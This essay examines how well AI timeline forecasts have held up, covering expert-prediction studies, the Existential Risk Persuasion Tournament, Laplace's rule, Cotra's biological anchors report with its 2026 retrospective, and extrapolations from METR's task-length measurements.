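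The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later. This range included 21 of the 62 predictions by experts and 13 of the 33 by other people. Experts often disagreed by fifty years. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these followed much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts seemed to predict AI no better than anyone else, and that recent predictions could well contain the same errors as the failed ones. They found no support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

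A forecast of success in about 20 years is convenient for a researcher, because the date is near enough to make the work seem important and too far off for anyone to disprove soon. But people can also arrive at it honestly. Suppose the chance of success is 3.4% in every year until someone succeeds. The median date is then always about 20 years away, and a forecaster who says so in 1960, 1980 and 2000 is right about the odds each time. There is still a one in eight chance that all three forecast dates (1980, 2000 and 2020) pass without success.

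The resemblance between the failed predictions and the others is also weak evidence, because the failed predictions were bound to be mostly short-range. A prediction made in 1980 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 32 years away.

### The misread column

Four years later, Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), she explains that the two researchers had apparently misread a column recording how each person made a prediction. Exactly 62 predictions had the label "expert authority", one of eight in that column. The label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts, while an expert who used a model got a different label. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others were in both groups, so the study had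 partly compared people with themselves.

Armstrong then compared predictions from four new groups. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% for people who worked on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group put it more than 75 years away. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the predictions of experts and non-experts no longer looked the same.

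In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had shared their data. He also argued that AI experts were still poor at predicting timelines, since they disagreed widely, many had already been wrong, and people rarely become expert at tasks like this one. He is right that the mistake doesn't affect these points. They are good reasons to distrust any single expert's date, but they don't show that experts know no more than journalists.

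AI Impacts also cleaned the data, cutting 95 entries to 65 in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, mainly by removing duplicates, predictions that one person repeated within ten years, and whole surveys entered as single predictions. The median date stayed at 2030. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for people who worked on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts suspects that this is partly selection, because early dates are more likely to reach the public and, as its *AI Timelines* page argues, people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it. Surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

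All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, and all six were wrong. But a 1970s survey of about ten times as many people suggests that most computer scientists at the time did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The failed predictions are therefore good evidence against trusting people who volunteer exciting dates, but much weaker evidence against trusting AI researchers as a group, who are often said to have always promised success within 20 years.

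### A tournament with superforecasters and experts

The best test so far of who can forecast AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then joined mixed teams in which superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other.

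The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, which it would pay after those dates. It couldn't do this for questions about 2100, so it rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts and writing persuasive explanations. This gave them a reason to learn what the others thought, but the whole group could still be wrong.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters did little to change each other's minds in four months of discussion. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run danger from AI. But they may not have been typical of their fields. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers point out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters,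 and that about half of the experts dropped out.

The tournament also asked when an AI system would pass four tests of conversation, knowledge, programming and game playing. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median superforecaster said 2060 and the median AI expert said 2046. Only nine AI experts answered this question.

### What the 2025 results showed

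By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The institute graded the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and published a summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the questions were about AI milestones. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

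| Result that AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI every time, the superforecasters by more. The four results were not independent, because faster progress in language models than expected raised all the scores together. If the results amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. If they had been independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, because the experts' probabilities would imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four results occurring, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000.

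The experts also did badly when progress was slow. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were further off. The AI and climate experts were different people, but both sets of experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The AI experts may have forecast better than the superforecasters because they understood AI better, or because experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field and AI happened to progress fast.

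Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The group medians were much more accurate than individuals. There is weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, which suits both rules. Someone who does well on such questions may have learned to expect little change, and that expectation is a poor guide to when AI will do something new.

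### Accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to use short-range accuracy to find out whose long-range forecasts to trust. It compared each participant's accuracy with the risk they assigned to various catastrophes by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

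Short-range skill may still be relevant. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, and participants differed little in accuracy, so the institute could easily have missed a modest link. It also compared accuracy with beliefs about catastrophe, not with dates for AGI. But the tournament results don't show that good forecasters expect AI to be either safe or dangerous.

### More recent forecasts of AI

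Some forecasts of AI progress have been about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a different survey, in which people predicted scores on five AI tests. The median forecast was about right for AI research tasks and very hard mathematics, and fairly close for using a computer and fixing software. It was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many thought that AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores. The second mistake is about what companies publish, so it is weak evidence of how well those respondents understood AI.

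The Forecasting Research Institute's later expert panel, whose median date for AGI is 2050 if AGI arrives this century, has also made forecasts that should be easier to grade. In spring 2026 the institute asked when AI would achieve an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. If AI reaches this level in 2027, all three medians will have been too late, with the superforecasters' the closest.

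In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but on this question they now expect faster progress. A reader who concluded from the tournament that superforecasters always underestimate AI progress, and so moved their new dates earlier, might be correcting for a mistake the superforecasters no longer make.

### Why short-range skill may not carry over

Armstrong and Sotala list the conditions in which experts tend to do well, including repeated tasks, quick feedback and problems that can be split into parts. AGI forecasters can split the problem into parts, but they get no feedback on the final date. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described the same difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, before the tournament began. Feedback on existential risk comes slowly, and it is hard to find short-range questions whose answers are good evidence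 about the long run.

Superforecasters have an advantage on short-range political and economic questions, but Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that this advantage extends to technology, distant dates or events unlike those they have forecast before.

People can also agree about the next few years but, because they reason differently, disagree widely about the next ten. Suppose one forecaster thinks the chance of AGI is 1% every year, and another thinks it is 1% in the first year and doubles each year after that. The first gives AGI a 6% chance of arriving within six years, and the second gives it 51%. If three years pass without AGI, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only 1.04 to 1. Both will look well calibrated, and their records will hardly help anyone choose between them.

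The tournament had a similar problem. According to a passage one reader quotes from the institute's report, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. Since both groups expected much the same thing in 2024, the events of that year can't show which of them is right about 2100.

### What a record can still expose

A record is most useful for finding people who are wrong in the same direction each time. If someone's dates for AI milestones have always been too late and they still use the same method, their next date will probably be too late as well. Four errors in one direction are not much evidence by themselves, because even with independent forecasts and accurate medians, all four results would fall on the same side of the median one time in eight. With ten forecasts, this would happen about one time in 500. The size of the errors also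 matters, as does whether one event could have caused them all.

The correction should apply only to similar questions. The superforecasters' record on mathematics tests is a reason to think they would underestimate AI performance on the next one. It is a weaker reason to move their AGI date, because an AI system can pass exams long before it can do most jobs. It is no reason to expect faster progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air.

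Readers can find some errors before a forecast's date passes. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. The median superforecaster gave 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 15% by 2070 but only 5% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so some people in each group must have contradicted themselves. The survey had no prizes, and people may have answered quickly. Still, anyone who wants to rely on one of these numbers has good reason to ask the forecaster to reconsider it.

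### A forecast from past failure

The simplest way to learn from failed predictions is to forget who made them and count the years without success. Laplace's rule assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first attempt every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaged over all these values, the chance of m failures in a row is 1/(m + 1), and the chance of m + n failures in a row is 1/(m + n + 1). After m failures, the chance of at least one success in the next n years is therefore

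1 − (m + 1)/(m + n + 1) = n/(m + n + 1).

AI became a field of research in 1956, so by 2026 researchers had been trying to build AGI for 70 years without success. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is then 10/81, or about 12%. The calculation requires no knowledge of computers, which makes it a useful check on forecasters who say 1% or 90%.

The rule's starting estimate is too high, because it assigns a 50% chance of success to the first year of research. If the chance for 1956 is set at 1 in 100 instead, the same method gives a 10/179 chance, or about 6%, of success in the next ten years.

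Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy develops this approach for transformative AI. Karnofsky explains in *AI Timelines* that Davidson used only how long people had been trying to build it, how many researchers and how much computing power they had used, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Davidson's central estimates of its probability were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Laplace's rule, applied in 2021 to the 65 years since 1956, would have given 19% by 2036.

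The answer depends on when the attempts began and what counts as one attempt. The examples below use Laplace's rule with round numbers and are not Davidson's own calculations.

| What counts as one attempt | Attempts so far | Attempts in the next ten years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since 1956 | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A year since 2012, when modern neural networks took off | 14 | 10 | 40% |
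| A year of one researcher's work, if the next decade brings as much work as all the years before it | 1 million | 1 million | 50% |
| A tenfold increase in computing power, if there have been 20 and there will be 3 more | 20 | 3 | 13% |

Counting months instead of years barely changes the estimate, from 12.3% to 12.5%. But if researchers' work matters more than the passing of time, success should come much sooner in a growing field than a count of months or years implies. If every unit of computing power counted as an attempt, three more tenfold increases in computing power would make success almost certain, which is hard to believe. The choice of unit depends on what causes progress in AI, which the rule doesn't specify.

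The method also doesn't account for how close researchers have come. It would give the same 12% for any goal that people had pursued for 70 years without success, whether they were nearly there or had made no progress. It also can't represent the view that AGI is impossible, because its probability approaches 100% as more years are added. Karnofsky uses Davidson's report mainly to decide how much proof to require of a forecast that transformative AI will come soon. He concludes that nobody should be too surprised if it does, because the field is young and investment is growing quickly.

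Used this way, 12% is a starting point, equivalent to odds of 10 to 71. Someone who thinks today's AI systems are five times as likely to exist if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is further off should raise the odds to 50 to 71, or about 41%. Staying at 12% requires arguing that AI would look much the same today even if AGI were still decades away.

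## The biological anchors report and its errors

Laplace's rule doesn't account for how far researchers still have to go. Ajeya Cotra tried to measure that distance by estimating how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and when somebody could afford that much. She wrote her report in 2019 and 2020 at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and her median date was about 2050. It's too early to know whether that date is wrong, but she also had to forecast chip prices, spending and algorithms, and we can now compare those forecasts with several years of data.

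### What Open Philanthropy did with it

Cotra (2020) shared the report on LessWrong in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines* and asked readers not to spread its charts widely. She wrote that the report might contain errors and that its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, relied on it anyway. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he calls the method the biggest input into his timelines apart from trust in other people. He describes it in *Forecasting Transformative AI* as the best available method for making a best guess.

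People disagree about how much the report influenced grants. Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that the foundation's staff told him to expect funding decisions about his institute, MIRI, to rest on roughly Cotra's view of timelines. He asked for evidence against this. One person replied on LessWrong that most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risks higher than Yudkowsky supposed, partly because many staff thought they could achieve more in those cases. Another remembers people around the foundation generally expecting AI sooner than the report did. These are all recollections, and they don't show what the foundation would have done differently if Cotra's median had been 2035.

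### From the brain to a training requirement

Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20% to 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. To estimate how much computing power such software would need, she began with the human brain, the one system known to have human intelligence. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, goes through her steps in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

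1. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP) per second. The middle of the range, 10¹⁵, comes from about 10¹⁵ synapses that each pass on about one signal a second.
2. Cotra compared human designs with evolved ones and assumed that AI would use its computation less efficiently than the brain. In Alexander's summary, this raises the figure to 10¹⁶.
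3. She assumed about ten operations for each parameter, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The network would then have 10¹⁵ parameters, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.
4. From past results on how training costs rise with size, she estimated the computation needed to train such a network.

The fourth step depends on what Cotra calls the horizon, or how long the system has to work on something before it can learn whether it did well. For a system learning to write books, the horizon is short if it gets feedback on each sentence and long if it has to finish a whole book first. Cotra considered horizons of minutes, hours and years, and each increase multiplied the requirement by about a thousand.

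She also tried three other ways of estimating the requirement, to make six anchors in all.

| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| What one brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| What all animals computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
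| A network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

The estimate for the computation a human brain does while growing up is 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds, or about 10²⁴ operations. That is hardly more than GPT-3 needed, so if it were enough, companies should have reached human-level AI almost at once. Cotra's model used a much higher median for this anchor, about 10²⁸. For evolution, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals and 10⁵ operations per animal per second, treating every animal as a nematode worm because the others hardly affect the total.

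The weights add up to 90%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are far too low.

### From the requirement to a date

At 2020 prices, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so a training run of 10³³ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra therefore made three projections:

- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years.
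- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years.
- The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of a large country's GDP, and after that would grow with the economy.

Together they give a forecast of effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. For each possible requirement, Cotra's model calculates the year in which some project can afford it, then combines the years using the weights in the table.

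Alexander reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gives it in slightly rounder numbers as 15% by 2036 with a median of about 2050, which she says was close to her overall view at the time. The update moves her median to about 2040 and her probability for 2036 to 35%. For the funder whose ten-year project would finish in 2036, the finished project would now need to be worth about 1.5 times as much as the best quick alternative, up from about 1.2 times.

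Strictly, the model estimates when somebody could afford to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. Cotra thought this would overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, because companies would also need data, testing and perhaps regulatory approval. She thought it would understate the chance in the distant future, because someone would probably have found a different route by then.

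### What an error costs in years

Differences of several orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, sound hopeless for a forecast. They matter less than they seem to, because effective compute grows exponentially. If it grows by g orders of magnitude a year, an error of D orders in the requirement moves the date by

D / g years.

An error of three orders of magnitude moves the date by 6 years if g is 0.5 and by 15 years if g is 0.2. Even a 17-order error, the gap between the estimates for a childhood and for all of evolution, moves it by 34 years if g is 0.5.

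In 2022, Alexander was nervous that four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, although the numbers behind them were wildly different. Dividing by g partly explains this, because it shrinks the differences. All six anchors also use the same projections of prices, spending and algorithms, so if those projections were too slow, all six dates would be too late.

An error in the growth rate, g, matters more because it applies to the whole distance. Covering twelve orders of magnitude takes 24 years at 0.5 orders a year, but 12 years at 1 order a year. A reader with a day to spend on the report would therefore have done better to examine the growth rates than the assumptions about nematodes.

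### Whether the brain is any guide

Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that people had tried to forecast AI from biology before and failed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010 and that strong AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without producing strong AI.

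Yudkowsky argues that when AI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the first but knew almost nothing about the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to ruin the forecast. Cotra had numbers for all three, but Yudkowsky thought they described a method nobody would use. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He also pointed out that her median was 30 years away, the same distance that AI forecasts always give according to a half-joking rule called Platt's Law.

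Karnofsky replied that Cotra had not assumed that anyone would use this method. She argued that once one very expensive route becomes affordable, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. The calculation therefore gives a soft upper bound on the date. He also thought past forecasts fitted Platt's Law only loosely. His own median was 40 years away, and several people he knew who had read the same report had medians of 15 years or less.

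That last point rebuts the claim that the method always produces 30 years. But it also makes the report a poor source for a date, since careful readers reached estimates ranging from 15 to 40 years.

### Bounds and prior beliefs

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes to critics that companies almost certainly won't build transformative AI in the way the model describes, that computing power probably isn't the only obstacle, and that the model leaves out factors that are sure to matter. He uses the model to decide which probabilities are defensible. He could sympathise with a probability of transformative AI anywhere from 10% to 50% by 2036, from 25% to 75% by 2060, and from a third to 90% by 2100.

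These ranges are wide, but some current forecasts already fall outside one of them. Anyone whose median is now before 2036, as Daniel Kokotajlo's is, puts a higher probability on AI arriving by that year than Karnofsky's ceiling. An argument that AI should arrive *by* the time a huge training run is affordable doesn't rule out an earlier arrival. Karnofsky based his ceiling on other considerations, such as the time needed to assemble training data. Cotra treated her result as a rough central estimate, and most people who quoted "2050" probably did too.

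Jennifer Lin disputed the upper bound in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022). She questioned whether making the neural networks of 2022 larger could produce AGI. She also argued that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that contains a workable one and is small enough to search. If she is right, a programmer imitating evolution could search the wrong set of designs and fail, even with as much computation as evolution used.

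A commenter who disagreed with Lin attributed the dispute to prior beliefs. By this account, Lin thought it about 50% likely that the brain has some special design which such a search would miss, while Cotra put the chance at about 10% and the commenter at 5% at most. If this possibility is what Cotra's reserved 10% covers, and it adds no chance of AI before 2100, then raising the reserve to 50% cuts the chance of transformative AI by 2052 from 50% to 28%. The chance by 2100 drops to about 44%, so the median falls in the next century. Lowering the reserve to 5% raises the chance by 2052 only to about 53%. The report contains no measurement that settles which prior is right.

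David Roodman had made a more technical objection in April 2020, before the report was public. His main concern in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* was how Cotra combined different frameworks. Suppose two anchors give 10³⁰ and 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If they are independent measurements of one quantity, the best combined estimate is 10³³ with a standard deviation of 2.1 orders. If they are rival theories and only one can be right, the average is still 10³³, but the standard deviation is 4.2 orders. Cotra's weights treat the anchors as rivals. This seems reasonable for the anchors based on a childhood and on the whole of evolution, but less so for the neural network anchors that differ only in their horizon.

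### What the 2026 check found

In February 2026, Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of Cotra's assumptions with measured growth rates from Epoch.

| Growth per year | Cotra's assumption | Epoch's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

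The 2.8 follows from the other two figures in its column. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, which was harder than it looks now. She forecast a $1 billion training run for 2025. According to one reply to Yudkowsky on LessWrong, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra's figure for computing power was somewhat too low because she left out the length of training runs, which companies have increased.

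The report's large error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Effective compute grew by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year instead of the forecast 0.56, and algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference. Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems released between 2012 and 2019. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold and was halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate of progress because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test, but not at transformative AI, which doesn't exist yet.

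Cotra's reasoning was sensible, but she adjusted in the wrong direction. Alexander says later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold depending on how hard the task is, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task. Algorithms for the most advanced AI have improved much faster. Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on this input and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

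### How much of the gap each error explains

Crox got a date of 2030 when he corrected the growth rates in a 2023 model by Tom Davidson. That model extended Cotra's work by letting AI speed up AI research, and had already brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. The correction therefore accounts for a 13-year shift in Davidson's model rather than a 20-year shift in Cotra's.

A simplified version of Cotra's model gives a rough answer. Alexander estimates that effective compute must grow by about twelve orders of magnitude. At Cotra's rate of 0.56 orders a year, it grows by 2.8 orders by 2025. In her forecast, spending then doubles only every two years, which lowers the rate to about 0.38. Around 2042, spending reaches 1% of American GDP and the rate falls to about 0.25. Total growth reaches twelve orders in about 2053, close to her median.

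| Assumptions | Year |
|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2053 |
| Algorithms improve 3.0 times a year | 2035 |
| Computing power grows 3.6 times a year | 2038 |
| Both | 2032 |

Correcting algorithms alone removes 18 of the 21 years, and Alexander is right that this would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. But correcting computing power alone removes 15, even though the error in the measured rate was small, mostly because it cancels the slowdown Cotra expected after 2025. The two corrections overlap, so there is no single correct way to divide the 21 years between them.

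The second correction is also partly a new forecast. If the computing power used in the largest training run grew 3.6-fold every year from 2025 to 2032, it would increase nearly 8,000-fold. Companies may manage that, but the growth between 2020 and 2025 doesn't prove they will.

When Alexander says the report was about 20 years too late, he is comparing Cotra's date with what people in the debate now believe, which he describes as a range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Some informed people give dates outside that range, including many on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, although the panelists were forecasting a different milestone. Epoch's figures show that two of Cotra's inputs were too low, but they cannot show that 2030 is right.

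They also don't test the training requirement. Kokotajlo once kept Cotra's other inputs, replaced her requirement with a lower one and got a median of about 2030. In the simplified model, getting that median would take a requirement about seven orders of magnitude lower than hers. If his lower requirement and Epoch's growth rates are both right, AI should already have arrived or be very close. So the fact that each correction leads to 2030 on its own is no reason to trust both.

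### Replies to the retrospective

In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander describes a problem found by one of his readers, David Schneider-Joseph, which Alexander said he had not heard before. Cotra assumed that AI uses computation less efficiently than the brain. Schneider-Joseph puts this penalty at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, more than in Alexander's earlier summary. Cotra based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same result in 2000 or 2040, so they provide little evidence about the state of AI algorithms in 2020.

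The model, however, applies the requirement to 2020 algorithms and subtracts algorithmic progress from that year on. If the comparisons describe the algorithms of some other year, the starting point is wrong. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress makes this flaw more serious. A 20-year mistake would amount to 2.3 orders of magnitude at Cotra's rate, but 9.5 at the measured rate, which would shift the final date by about nine years.

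Other readers thought Alexander had been too hard on Yudkowsky. Since 2024, companies have made large gains by letting models compute for longer on each question, and the amount of computation used in training doesn't capture this. These readers saw this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had said would upset Cotra's calculation. Alexander considers the change too small to count as a new paradigm or to explain much of the error.

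Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's timelines were too long, but his account of how AI would develop has held up less well. He argued that people would look for a better method if the current one was going to take until the 2050s. So far, progress has come mostly from scaling up the method he expected to stall, and it continued after GPT-4.

### What a reader could have found in 2020

Cotra had published her spreadsheet, named her weakest input and said how she had adjusted it. A reader in 2020 could therefore have put the unadjusted 16-month halving time from Hernandez and Brown back into the model, even without Epoch's figures for the next five years. In the simplified version, this moves the date from 2053 to about 2043.

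The same reader could have adjusted further in Cotra's direction, to a halving time of five years, which gives about 2062. A check in 2020 would have shown that one paper about image recognition, and a judgement about how to read it, could move the date by almost 20 years. It would not have shown that 2043 was the better answer, because Cotra had acknowledged that some people would want a faster rate and others a slower one.

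Alexander experimented with the spreadsheet in 2022. He sped up algorithmic progress to a halving every 18 months, but also slowed the fall in hardware prices, cut the spending limit to a tenth, lowered economic growth and changed the weights. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't "really do much". Faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward, while costlier hardware and lower spending push it back, so the effects partly cancelled out. If he had changed one input at a time, he would have seen how much the median depended on algorithms.

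Others came closer. A blogger called Nostalgebraist complained that the model's results mostly followed from an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and added in passing that the algorithm forecast deserved little trust. Marius Hobbhahn, who now works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data. He also noticed that she had entered single values for hardware prices and algorithmic progress instead of ranges, which made her too confident. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely, and using a wide range for algorithms alone would have raised that chance.

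A reader in 2020 could also have made Schneider-Joseph's objection, since it requires no later data. The reader only had to ask what kidneys have to do with the algorithms of a particular year. But checking the report could not have produced a better training requirement. Later forecasters have mostly kept effective compute and looked for something other than the brain on which to base the requirement. AI Futures Project, for instance, bases its requirement for an AI that can replace a company's programmers on the length of coding tasks that current systems can complete.

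## Extrapolating METR's measurements of task length

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, tests what AI systems can do without human help. Since March 2025 it has published a chart of the longest software tasks that leading systems can complete, and the line on the chart has risen steeply. AI Futures Project uses these measurements, and many readers extend the line to a date they care about. That takes a minute, but it takes longer to check how far the measurements support this and whether the date has anything to do with AGI.

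### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. They assembled 170 tasks that a computer can grade. One of the shortest is to pick out a certain type of file from a list of four, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longest is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours.
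2. They timed skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists on most of the tasks. The geometric mean of the successful attempts became the task's length.
3. They ran each AI model about eight times on every task and recorded how often it succeeded.
4. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

Here t is the task's length and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

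The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long a task would take a person, not how long the AI works alone. The AI usually finishes much faster, if it finishes at all. Its chance of success averages about half across 12-hour tasks but varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of just over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

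Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this rate more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower every model's score without changing the growth rate much.

### Two revisions in 2026

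In January 2026, METR expanded its task suite to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR (2026) estimated 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Some of that speed came from the choice of tasks. On the old suite, horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new suite better, but says its mix of difficulty is probably slightly different because METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

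METR then found a mistake in its own statistics. Its software had been penalising steep curves, which made every model's curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so correcting the mistake in March cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Alexander Barry explained the error in a note for METR (2026), which gives the corrected horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 11 hours 59 minutes.

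### Making a forecast

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target / present horizon).

Kwa and colleagues chose a target of 167 hours, or one working month, partly because new employees often take about that long to become productive. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings. The table starts from February 2026 and includes two harder targets.

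| Target | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 131 days | At 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 3.8 | 11 months (January 2027) | 16 months (June 2027) | 26 months (April 2028) |
| One month, 80% success | 7.2 | 21 months | 31 months | 49 months |
| One year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 7.4 | 22 months | 32 months | 50 months |

All three rates predate the March correction and the 12-hour figure came after it, but the mismatch matters little. Task length doubled about 6.5 times between early GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), and cutting the 320 minutes by 20% removes only a third of a doubling. That would lengthen the doubling time by about 5% and move the projected date for month-long tasks by less than a month.

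The choice of rate matters much more, since it moves the date by 15 months. The 89-day rate is the most recent but is based on the least data. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven leading models. For the 131-day rate, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days. That interval alone puts the one-month date anywhere from 13 to 20 months away.

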